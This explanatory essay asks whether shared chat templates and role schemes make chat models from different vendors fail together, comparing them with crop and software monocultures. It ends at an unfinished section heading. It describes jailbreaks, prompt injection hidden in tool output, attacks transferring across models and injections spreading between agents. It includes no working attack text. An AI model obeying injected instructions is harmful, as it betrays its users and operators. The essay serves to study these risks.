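# Do shared chat conventions make AI systems from different vendors fail together?

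## Chat templates, roles and the meaning of correlated failure

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Qwen, is a language model that a company has trained to hold a conversation. At bottom, these models all produce text that fits the text they receive. But a conversation has several parties, only some of whom may give orders. Vendors handle this with chat conventions. They mark where each message begins and ends, give each speaker a role with a certain authority, and train the model to respect these boundaries and roles.

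Competing AI companies have ended up with rather similar chat conventions. This is convenient for developers who build on their models, but it also raises the worry that one attack or mistake could make many vendors' systems fail at once. How serious that worry is depends on what the systems have in common.

### From a conversation to one stream of text

For example, a railway company instructs the assistant on its website to answer briefly. A traveller asks when the last train to Leeds leaves, a timetable program returns 23:05, and the assistant passes the time on. The company's software stores this exchange as a list of four messages (not counting the assistant's request to the timetable program). Each message has some content and a role, which is system, user, tool or assistant.

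The model takes its input as a single stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. A chat template is the rule that turns the list of messages into that stream. In the railway exchange, each message becomes roughly an opening marker, the name of its role, its text and a closing marker. The "system" message with the instruction to answer briefly comes first, followed by the "user" message with the question about Leeds and the "tool" message with the time. The stream then ends with an opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. When it produces a closing marker, the software stops it and shows the traveller what it wrote.

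That dangling last piece matters. Without it, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a model may go on writing the user's message instead of answering it. (Hugging Face is the company that hosts most openly available models and maintains the most common software for running them.) Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, a study of security flaws that chat templates introduce, write the pattern for a single question as

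x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where b opens a message, e closes it, r₁ and r₂ name the two speakers, m is what the user typed, and ⊕ joins the pieces end to end. Of the six pieces, the user is supposed to supply only m.

Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* gives a short example of the same pattern. A user's "Hello" becomes seven tokens: 100264 for the opening marker, 882 for "user", 198 for a line break, 9906 for "Hello", 100265 for the closing marker, then 100264 again and 78191 for "assistant". The vendor reserves numbers for the two markers, but the role names are ordinary words.

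Role tags mark where each speaker's text begins and ends. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write that a tag should convey to the model who is speaking, how to treat the words and what to write next. A user tag means that the text comes from outside, could be hostile and needs a response. An assistant tag marks the model's own text, which it should trust and continue. A tool tag marks material that the model should use but never obey. Models that reason before they answer have another tag for their reasoning.

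The application, not the model, sets the role of each message, so a role tag is only as reliable as the application. A developer can even insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

### Who outranks whom, and how models learn it

A role scheme is the set of speakers that a model distinguishes, together with the authority of each. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, distinguishes five speakers. OpenAI writes system messages, the builder of an application writes developer messages, and the other three speakers are the user, the assistant and tools. Instructions from OpenAI override those of the developer, which override those of the user. If two instructions have equal rank, the later one takes precedence. Assistant messages, tool messages and text that a user quotes have no authority by default. If the timetable program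 returned an instruction along with the departure time, the assistant should treat that instruction as information, unless somebody with authority had asked it to follow what the program returned.

Other descriptions of the ranking agree on the top roles but differ on the lower ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models that anyone may download, ranks assistant messages above tool messages, whereas the *Model Spec* gives neither any authority. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) describe the general practice as ranking system, user, assistant and tool output, from highest to lowest.

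The "system" message can also hold different people's instructions depending on the vendor. In Microsoft's guide, the application's builder uses it to describe the assistant, its personality and its rules. In OpenAI's sample conversation for gpt-oss, the system message contains the model's identity, the date and some technical settings, while the request for a friendly tone is in the developer message. The railway company's "answer briefly" would therefore go in the system message under Microsoft's scheme and in the developer message under OpenAI's.

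A model learns what these markers mean only through training. Training usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably reply to a user. The developer then fine-tunes it on example conversations formatted with the chat template, so it learns the replies and the markers together. In preference tuning, people or a model standing in for them compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the better ones. Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. OpenAI pre-trained the gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge, then taught them reasoning and tool use with reinforcement learning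 similar to that used for its earlier o3 model. In this later phase, it also taught them to refuse illicit requests, resist attempts to change their minds, and follow the order of priority among roles.

### How vendors converged

The present conventions go back largely to one release, which Willison (2023), in *A simple Python wrapper for the ChatGPT API*, dates to 1 March 2023. OpenAI began letting developers' programs send requests to the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Keshwani quotes, developers would send a list of messages instead of a block of text, and OpenAI would still turn that list into tokens, using a new format called Chat Markup Language (ChatML). Rickard (2023), in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, noticed straight away that developers could read about ChatML but could not yet write it themselves. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its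 own cloud, let customers write raw ChatML for one early version of GPT-3.5, and retired that version for standard use in February 2025.

Makers of openly available models then each invented their own markup for the message list. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) describes three formats in use by October 2023: one resembling an instant-messenger log, one with a bracketed tag for each role, and ChatML. A model given the wrong format performs noticeably worse, but no error message appears. Hugging Face considered a single standard but concluded that it was too late, because several important models had already been trained on different formats.

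Hugging Face instead gave every model a place to store its own template, a short program stored with the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Previously, Hugging Face's software had set the format for a whole class of models, so all Llama models, for instance, were formatted the same way. Now a developer could pass the same list of messages to any model and let the template add the markup. Developers no longer saw the formatting differences between models, though these remained in the text each model received.

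Hugging Face recommended ChatML for new models as the closest thing to a standard, and many developers followed that advice or chose it independently. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* says there was no standard yet, so PyTorch's *ChatMLFormat*, a documentation page for a widely used training library, overstates the case when it lists ChatML as the default for Hugging Face models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls ChatML the most widely used chat template. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* shows that Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses ChatML with an added block for the model's reasoning.

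The message list spread further than the markup did. NVIDIA's *Data Format* specifies the same list structure, with the usual three roles, for training conversations that are input to Hugging Face's template function. Rival providers, including Google and DeepSeek, accept requests in OpenAI's format, so customers can switch providers with few changes to their code.

OpenAI meanwhile moved on from the format that others had copied. Its gpt-oss models of August 2025 use a new format, Harmony, which has its own reserved tokens. Harmony identifies the speaker of a message and can also specify a recipient, such as a particular tool. It separates the assistant's output into channels for reasoning, tool calls and the answer that users see. OpenAI warns that the models perform their best only if the format is applied correctly. For example, software must remove the reasoning from earlier turns before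 sending a conversation back to the model.

### What is the same, what is similar, what is secret

The exact tags vary more than this history might suggest. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) sets out the templates of five small models from five companies, and no two match. Qwen2.5 uses ChatML, Llama 3.1 wraps the role name in a header, Phi-3 has a simplified tag, Mistral uses brackets, and an early DeepSeek model uses the plain words "User" and "Assistant". Templates can also differ within a model family. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), four sizes of one family use two different templates. With reasoning switched off, the two larger models receive an empty reasoning section before each reply and the two smaller ones do not, so the opening of a reply is 14 tokens long for the larger models and 10 for the smaller ones. The assistant's role name in that family is "model".

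Outsiders mostly cannot check whether closed models share chat templates. Chang and colleagues had public templates for six of the nine models in their experiments, but none for GPT-4o, Grok-3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The way attacks carried over made them suspect that the templates were related. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company leaves token formats and exact training recipes out of its public specification because they may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. That reason is fair, but outsiders still cannot tell how much OpenAI's current models share with those of other vendors.

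So the question of what vendors share has to be put separately for four layers.

| Layer | Much the same across vendors | Similar, with real differences | What closed vendors commonly keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role tags | The markers themselves, among models that use ChatML | The habit of marking each boundary and naming the speaker | The actual tags |
| Role scheme | User and assistant, usually with a system role | Who writes system messages; where tools rank | System messages that the vendor adds itself |
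| Training recipe | Pre-training first, conversations afterwards | Preference tuning, reinforcement learning, safety training | The data and the exact steps |
| Software that builds and serves the prompt | The list of messages with roles and content | The programs that run the models | Filters and monitoring around the model |

Two systems can share one layer and differ in the others. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different role tags, as Hugging Face points out. Models that generate text in quite different ways can also share a chat template. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. One of them, Dream, uses ChatML like Qwen, and another, LLaDA, uses headers like those of Llama 3. A flaw in the ChatML markers could therefore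 affect Qwen and Dream but not Zephyr, while a flaw that Mistral's base model picked up in pre-training could affect Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct despite their different tags.

### Monoculture and correlated failure

A monoculture is a population whose members share a trait, so whatever defeats the trait can defeat them all. Correlated failure means that systems fail on the same occasions more often than their separate failure rates would predict. Monoculture concerns how systems are built, while correlated failure concerns how they have performed, and either can occur without the other. For example, many systems may share a template for years without anyone finding a fault in it, and systems with nothing in common may all get a question wrong because it is hard.

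Suppose five systems each fail on 10% of occasions. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all the failures have one common cause, the systems always fail together, so the chance is 1 in 10.

Each system is equally reliable in both cases, and the average number of failures per occasion is the same, at 0.5, but the failures bunch together differently. At least one of the five systems fails on about 41% of occasions (1 − 0.9⁵) if failures are independent, and on only 10% if they have a common cause. A company that suffers whenever any of its systems fails would therefore prefer the common cause. But a common cause also makes it ten thousand times more likely that all five fail together, which is worse for a company that asks five models the same question in the hope that at least one gets it right.

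Real cases will usually lie between these extremes, and even a small shared cause can make joint failure much more common. Suppose a common cause makes all five systems fail on 1% of occasions, and each system fails independently on one in eleven of the rest, which keeps its total failure rate at 10%. All five now fail together on just over 1% of occasions, about a thousand times as often as they would if all their failures were independent. Nine tenths of each system's failures are still its own, and somebody who looked at the systems one at a time would notice nothing unusual.

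### Attackers and innocent mistakes

The calculation assumes that occasions arise at random, but an attacker chooses them. The attacker may use a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, or a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads so that it obeys them as if they came from its user. Someone who has found an input that works can send it as often as they like, so a 10% failure rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often a model will fail under attack. A shared weakness saves the attacker work, because they can find it once and try to exploit it in every system that has it. Researchers call it transfer when an attack made against one model also works on another.

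An accidental shared error turns up in everyday use without anyone looking for it. It can last a long time because a formatting fault tends to make answers worse without stopping them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a case from within one project. The developers trained a family of open models on nine combinations of formats for describing and calling tools, so that the models would not depend on a single syntax. They found it surprisingly hard to make every format expose the information needed to use a tool. In one evaluation, fixing a simple bug raised accuracy on a standard test of tool calls from 74.65% to 76.98%.

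That bug concerned one developer's models. A mistake in a widely used component would spread further. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* is an unofficial replacement for the templates supplied with several Qwen models, meant to fix rendering errors and stalled agents. The same file works in LM Studio, llama.cpp, vLLM and other programs for running models, so it would spread a new fault as easily as a repair.

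Models can also become more alike without any of them malfunctioning. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models did an open-ended writing exercise with and without their chat templates. Their outputs were more similar with the templates. Without them, the models produced a wider range of metaphors, such as time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. Convergence on a metaphor is harmless, but if models converged on a wrong answer in the same way, a second opinion would be worthless. It is unclear how much of the convergence the templates cause. Removing the template also takes a model out of the format it learned in training, so some of the added variety may be disorder. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the template's markers from that of the assistant training that goes with them.

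## What crop and software monocultures show

People make things uniform because it costs less, and chat models are a recent example. Crops and software have a longer history of uniformity, and both have suffered large simultaneous failures. Researchers have since worked out in some detail which shared trait failed and whether more variety would have helped.

### The corn blight of 1970

A corn plant carries its male flowers in a tassel at the top and its female flowers on the ears. To produce hybrid seed, a company grows two lines next to each other and has to stop the mother line from pollinating itself. For a long time, workers did this by pulling off its tassels by hand. A type of corn discovered in the 1940s made this unnecessary because it produces no viable pollen. Plants inherit this trait from their mother through the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, so breeders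 could add it to many different lines and leave the genes in the nucleus largely unchanged.

Seed companies used this "Texas male-sterile cytoplasm" widely from the early 1960s. In *The Corn Blight Problem*, a Purdue University account of the epidemic and its aftermath, Bauer estimates that 85 to 90% of US corn grown in 1970 contained it. When companies adopted it, they did not know that it had a serious drawback.

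The drawback was greater susceptibility to southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that had done little damage in the United States before 1969. Around that time a new race of the fungus, race T, appeared. According to the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993), the gene that made the pollen sterile also made the plants more susceptible to this race. Farmers could choose among many hybrids, but nearly all of them had this weakness. The plant scientist Art Hooker warned of this in the spring of 1970. He observed, in a passage reproduced in AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, that the hybrids were genetically varied because they drew on many inbred lines, but that they shared the same cytoplasm.

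Another disease, yellow leaf blight, had given an earlier sign. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025), a researcher recalls that the female plants in seed fields were badly blighted while the male plants beside them had little damage. The researcher and a colleague then planted lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. Those with the Texas cytoplasm were susceptible, and the others were resistant.

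Race T spread through Florida, Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi and neighbouring states between late February and June 1970. Moist winds then carried huge numbers of spores to Kentucky, Tennessee and eastern Missouri, and later to Illinois, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio. By late August the disease had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. In favourable weather it could kill a susceptible plant in 10 to 14 days, and farmers could hardly replace a crop they had already planted.

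Forecasters expected 83.1 bushels an acre in July, but by December the estimate had fallen to 71.7. Bauer puts the national loss at about 15%, or 700 million bushels, though drought accounts for part of that. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) gives a similar figure of 16%, worth about $8 billion in today's money. AgWeb's figure of 25% is hard to reconcile with the harvest.

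The loss was enormous, but far smaller than the share of corn that carried the trait. Some fields lost nearly everything, while drought limited the fungus in the western Corn Belt. Bauer lists three requirements for the epidemic: a susceptible plant, a fungus able to attack it, and warm, damp weather.

The weather also helps explain why the epidemic lasted only one year. In 1971 the fungus was present earlier than in 1970 because it had survived the winter in the Corn Belt. Outside the deep South, farmers planted 5 to 20% more resistant seed than expected, especially where the blight had been worst. But Bauer attributes the milder outbreak mainly to a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August. In late August, about 55% of the observed acreage had slight or mild infection and only about 5% had severe infection. The country had record corn yields that year.

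Balint-Kurti and Pataky consider the epidemic an unlucky and unusual consequence of a technology meant to make seed production more efficient, whereas textbooks often present it as a terrible mistake by breeders who ignored the dangers of uniformity. They have a point, since nobody could have tested the cytoplasm against race T before race T existed. But this also makes a monoculture hard to judge from its record. The Texas cytoplasm had been in wide use for years without a disaster, which was little evidence of what a new fungus would do to it. Oats had a similar history. According to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*, breeders had introduced the genes behind the corn blight and the Victoria blight of oats less than 30 years before each outbreak.

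### Counting varieties

The blight led the US National Academy of Sciences to examine other crops. Its 1972 report, *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, found that a few varieties dominated many of them. In 1969, two pea varieties covered 96% of the pea area, and nine wheat varieties covered half the wheat area. Six inbred lines went into the hybrids on 71% of the corn area. Duvick (1984), in *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, summarises the committee's conclusion that American crops were genetically vulnerable. The committee recommended that farmers grow more varieties of each crop, that breeders make the varieties more different from one another, and that the government do more to collect and store seed from disappearing strains.

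A count of varieties can miss the trait that matters. Sixty inbred lines with the Texas cytoplasm would have been as exposed to race T as six. Duvick argued from 1981 data that diversity had increased since 1969, but Smith replied that more varieties need not mean more diversity, because many of them share ancestors. In Duvick's survey, 64% of corn breeders said genetic vulnerability was not a serious problem in their crop, and only 5% considered it serious.

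Genetically varied plants can also be vulnerable to a single disease. American chestnut trees were genetically varied but shared a susceptibility to chestnut blight, and the fungus virtually destroyed them. The National Research Council regards such cases as unusual, and stresses that uniformity makes a crop vulnerable only when the plants share a trait that exposes them to some disease, pest or kind of weather.

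The number of vendors is a poor measure of variety among AI models, because models from different companies can share role tags or a base model.

### Mixing varieties of rice

A large trial in China's Yunnan Province tested whether planting a mixture of rice varieties reduces disease. *Genetic Diversity and Disease Control in Rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) reports that farmers planted mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999. The main disease there was rice blast, which is caused by a fungus. Farmers interplanted a glutinous rice, which is highly valued but catches blast easily, with a hybrid rice that resists it. Compared with single-variety control plots, the susceptible varieties had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more when grown in mixtures.

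A spore that lands on a resistant plant usually fails to infect it, so a mixture slows the disease's spread between plants. The trial's size matters because a small mixed plot surrounded by susceptible rice would keep receiving spores from its neighbours. Theory and earlier observation had suggested that mixtures suppress disease better over large areas, but experimental data were lacking.

Less disease was probably not the only reason for the higher yield. ECHO, an agricultural development organisation, notes the researchers' suggestion that the glutinous plants may also have caught more light in the mixture because they were taller. By the end of the trial the farmers had stopped using fungicides, which saved them money. They harvested by hand, so they could easily separate the two kinds of grain, which would be harder with a combine harvester.

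Mixing varieties does not always work, and some of the combinations the researchers tried failed to control blast. The National Research Council writes that blends can prevent an epidemic only if some of the varieties have effective resistance. A blend of varieties that are all susceptible would therefore do little good, however much they differed in other ways. Mixing should also matter less for a disease that barely spreads. For example, a new race of a soil fungus may stay in one field for decades if seed does not carry it elsewhere.

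Resistance may not last, either, because fungi evolve. Windborne ones often overcome a single resistance gene quickly. Two seasons are too short to show how long the hybrid rice would keep protecting its neighbours.

### The argument over Windows

In September 2003, seven security specialists applied the farming argument to Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. Nearly all computers therefore had the same vulnerabilities, and the internet connected them. When a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, infected one machine, the next probably had the same vulnerabilities. The specialists gave Nimda and Slammer as examples.

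They distinguished two ways an attack can threaten a whole society. It can hit a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or it can cascade through ordinary machines. A government can concentrate its experts on indispensable targets, but not on millions of home and office computers, whose users mostly know little about security.

A spare, identical computer can take over if a disk fails at random, but an attack that defeats the first computer will also defeat the spare. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted organisations to use more than one kind of operating system, much as farmers grow more than one crop. They also wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy, because Microsoft's tight integration of its products made it hard for customers to leave.

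The report was not neutral, since its publisher was a trade association that had already argued against Microsoft in the antitrust proceedings of the 1990s. Geer, the lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report appeared (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006).

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later questioned the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that it underestimates the cost of variety. An organisation with two operating systems needs people who understand both, and experts who look after one system may make it far more secure than less expert staff could make two. Two systems are also not much variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato that South American farmers grow. Schneier adds that a network is mainly as secure as its weakest part, so every additional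 system gives an attacker another way in.

Whether that last objection is decisive depends on what an organisation fears. A second operating system makes matters worse if one compromised machine can expose everything, but it may be worth the expense if the organisation can survive losing half its machines and not all of them.

### Which attacks variety stops

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, made a more systematic case against Geer and colleagues. They considered the usual view of software monocultures oversimplified and misleading, and asked how attackers would react to a change in defences. Their analysis followed an October 2007 workshop on a US Air Force plan to put virtually the same operating system and applications on all new desktop computers. Fred Schneider's workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave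 Software* (2008), divides attacks into three classes, which software variety affects differently.

| Attack | What it exploits | If all machines are alike | If machines differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | Mistakes in how somebody installed or set up the software | Experts can prepare one setup with great care | Some machine is likely to have a bad setup |
| Technology attack | Errors in the software's design or code | One attack can work on every machine | One attack works on only some machines |
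| Trust attack | Machines that trust one another too readily | The attacker has fewer different flaws to choose from | The attacker can enter through the weakest machine and go on from there |

The workshop's participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common because they were the easiest, so they advised the Air Force to go ahead with its uniform desktops. But they expected attackers to turn to technology attacks, to which a monoculture is particularly vulnerable, once configuration attacks became harder. The Air Force should therefore add artificial diversity, meaning automatic changes that make copies of the same program differ internally. The participants had no ready-made defence against trust attacks, but they recommended that machines on the same network trust each other less.

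This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture is always dangerous, but the advice depends on how common each class of attack is. The participants had no data on that, though they suspected the National Security Agency did. They also found no principled way to measure how diverse a set of systems is, which makes it hard to decide how much diversity is worth adding.

The workshop's remarks on standards are even more relevant to chat conventions. Any successful standard creates a monoculture, because many different products have to support the same features, and this gives attackers a reason to study those features. If the standard itself allows something dangerous, a company cannot avoid the danger by writing its own software, since any correct version will allow it too. Schneider's example is web-based email, whose standards let messages carry code that runs on the reader's computer.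 The workshop still thought it would be foolish to give up email or the standards, and advised the Air Force to look for the weaknesses in advance.

### How many flaws operating systems share

Geer and colleagues assumed that different operating systems would have different flaws. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues checked this in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), using reports from 1994 to 2010 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The reports covered eleven operating systems, including versions of Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD. After they removed unclear and disputed reports, 1,887 distinct vulnerabilities remained.

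The counts for the individual systems add up to 2,556, which is 669 more than the 1,887 distinct flaws, because a flaw that affects three systems is counted three times. Each shared flaw adds at least one to that difference, so at most 669 flaws were shared, and at least 1,218, or about 65%, affected just one of the eleven systems.

That is a cautious minimum, and the average combines closely related systems with very different ones. Windows 2000, Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 count as three systems, although they are successive versions of one product line. Garcia and colleagues found relatively few common vulnerabilities for most pairs of systems, so an organisation can gain much from variety if it chooses its systems carefully.

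*Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013), the longer version of the study, shows what such a gain would mean for a critical service. Suppose the service runs on four computers that compare results and can tolerate one bad computer. If all four are identical, an attacker who finds one unknown flaw can use it on a second computer with little extra effort, and the service fails. If the computers have no flaws in common, the attacker needs two different flaws. In general, a system of 3f + 1 computers tolerates f bad ones, so the attacker needs f + 1 different flaws. Finding them takes longer, and somebody may repair the first flaw before the attacker finds the last.

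Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the data have limits. The database records vulnerabilities, not break-ins, so it does not show how often attackers used each flaw. If a flaw that two systems share needs a different attack on each, the count exaggerates the danger. On the other hand, the count covers only flaws that people have found and reported. It also cannot show that the remaining failures are independent, and programs written by separate teams can fail together more often than chance would predict.

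### Shuffling the memory

An organisation can also keep one operating system and vary its copies. The best-known method is address randomisation. A running program keeps its instructions and data at numbered addresses in memory, and many attacks only work if the attacker knows the address of a particular piece of code. When every copy of a program has the same layout, an attacker can find that address once and use it everywhere. Address randomisation puts the pieces in different places on different occasions. The program works as before, but an attack that uses the wrong address usually makes the program crash.

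Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would include this kind of protection. Geer told eWeek that he felt totally vindicated. He was partly justified, although the change did not create the competing operating systems he had wanted. It added some variation within the monoculture, which is closer to what Birman and Schneider would recommend.

Randomisation helps only as long as the attacker cannot find out the layout. *N-Variant Systems* lists several ways this can happen, including leaks, insiders and too little randomness. Shacham and colleagues measured the last of these in 2004, in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*. They attacked a web server on a 32-bit Linux system, where there were only 65,536 possible positions. The server replaced each process that crashed, so they could keep guessing, and the attack succeeded after 216 seconds on average. A new random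 layout after every crash would only have doubled the expected number of guesses. The researchers recommended 64-bit systems, which have room for far more positions.

Even if an attack on one computer takes under four minutes, randomisation still hinders an attacker who wants to take over many computers at once. Suppose a million computers each choose one of 65,536 layouts at random. A single guess, tried on every computer, then succeeds on about 15 of them, whereas without randomisation it would succeed on all million. The attacker can guess again, but this takes time and causes many crashes, which somebody may notice.

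Those crashes also do harm. Schneider's report describes artificial diversity as a way of turning break-ins into outages. That may be a good exchange for a bank, because a thief does more harm than an hour offline. The benefit is less clear for a military command system, which may need to stay available. Randomisation also does not help against an attack that uses a legitimate feature, because it leaves the program's intended behaviour unchanged. Some researchers have proposed an equivalent for chat models that randomises role tags.

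### An outage without an attacker

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The update, meant to help Falcon recognise suspicious activity, referred to 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory outside the permitted area. Because Falcon ran in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the crashes also disrupted hospitals, banks and broadcasters.

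CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That stopped more computers from receiving it but did not repair the ones that had already crashed. Many of these crashed every time they restarted, before they could receive a correction, so technicians had to fix them one by one.

The 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, whereas 85 to 90% of the corn crop had the fatal trait during the blight. A component with a small market share can therefore cause widespread disruption if its customers include enough organisations that other people depend on. The airlines competed with one another and ran their own computer systems, but they happened to buy protection from the same company. Computers running macOS or Linux were unaffected, even if they had Falcon installed, because the faulty update was for Windows.

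### Four conditions for failing together

These cases suggest that four conditions have to hold before many systems fail at the same time:

1. The systems share a trait, such as a cytoplasm, an operating system or a security program.
2. That trait is the one that fails. Hybrids with different nuclear genes all caught the blight, because their nuclear genes did not protect them.
3. The trigger reaches most of the systems quickly. Spores needed months to travel from Florida to Minnesota, while CrowdStrike's update reached millions of computers in little over an hour.
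4. Repair is slower than spread. Farmers had to wait for the next planting, and technicians had to visit computers in person.

The last two conditions work together, and a simple model shows how. Suppose each infected computer contacts β others per hour, a share s of the computers have the flaw, and technicians repair infected computers at a rate γ. Early in the outbreak, while most vulnerable computers are still healthy, the number of infected ones grows roughly as

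I(t) = I₀ e^((βs − γ)t)

where I₀ is the number at the start. The outbreak grows if βs is larger than γ and dies out if it is smaller. Say that each infected computer contacts one other per hour and that γ is 0.4. If 90% of computers have the flaw, the number of infected ones doubles about every 83 minutes. If only 30% have it, the outbreak shrinks. Variety has then protected even the computers with the flaw, because the infection seldom reaches them. Something similar probably happened to the glutinous rice in Yunnan.

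Faster repair can have the same effect as more variety, and uniformity may make repair faster. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose in *Application Communities* that many copies of the same program watch for attacks together, with any copy that detects an attack notifying the others. This is easier if the copies are identical, since an attack that defeats one is likely to threaten the others.

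The conditions also suggest a different remedy for each failure. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the update to a few thousand computers first, without changing who used its software. A staged release would not have helped against race T, because nobody controlled where the spores went.

### Where the comparison with AI models is weak

The biggest difference is that chat models do not normally infect one another. A blighted plant produces more spores and an infected computer can attack its neighbours, but a jailbroken model does not pass the jailbreak on. An attacker has to send it to each system, or publish it so that other people do. Resistant neighbours protected the glutinous rice, but models without a flaw therefore do little to protect models that have it. This could change where AI agents read each other's messages, since a prompt injection might spread from one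 to the next.

Most businesses also choose among only a handful of leading models, far fewer than the hundreds of varieties available to a farmer or plant breeder. Each model is already a monoculture among its own customers, who may number in the millions. Similar chat conventions across vendors add to that risk, but a company that relies on one vendor is exposed to that vendor's mistakes even if no other vendor makes them.

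Repair may be faster or slower than in the older cases, depending on how the model is distributed and where the fault lies. A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can change the software around it for all customers at once, without needing access to their computers. Downloaded copies of an open model stay as they are until their users replace them. A developer can correct a mistake in a chat template by editing a short program, but a bad habit learned in training may take more training to remove, and it can be hard to tell whether the habit has gone.

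Computers that loaded CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed, but a chat model may refuse a harmful request nine times and comply the tenth, because vendors usually set models to generate text with some randomness. A shared trait may therefore only make failure more likely, and models that share it won't necessarily fail on the same occasion.

Causes are harder to identify in chat models than in crops. The Wisconsin researchers could compare plants that were identical except for their cytoplasm. Nobody has an equivalent comparison for the leading chat models, which differ in data, size, training and safeguards all at once.

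## Telling shared failure from coincidence

Chat models from different vendors often make the same mistakes. This may be because the models share a flaw, or because some questions are hard for any model. Vendors could remove a shared flaw by building their models differently, but that wouldn't make a hard question easier. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make critical programs safer by having several people each write their own version.

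### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The engineers' method is called N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, a computer runs every version on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. Airbus used a two-version form to control the slats and flaps of the A310. If the versions fail independently, joint failures should be extremely rare, as in the earlier calculation with five systems.

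*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

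Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Contact between classmates does not explain the shared failures, because all the shared faults in the researchers' preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program failed all of them too.

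Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

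Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same tests. The cosine mistake made the affected programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. The straight-line mistake, by contrast, caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. When two systems have the same defect, the rest of their design still affects whether they fail together.

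The experiment covered a single problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Its conclusions also annoyed some supporters of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment did show a benefit from extra versions. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out that groups of three programs, with a majority vote, were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

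Interest in N-version programming has recently revived because language models have made programs easy to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, they are presumably much less independent than versions written by 27 students at two universities.

### How difficulty makes independent programs fail together

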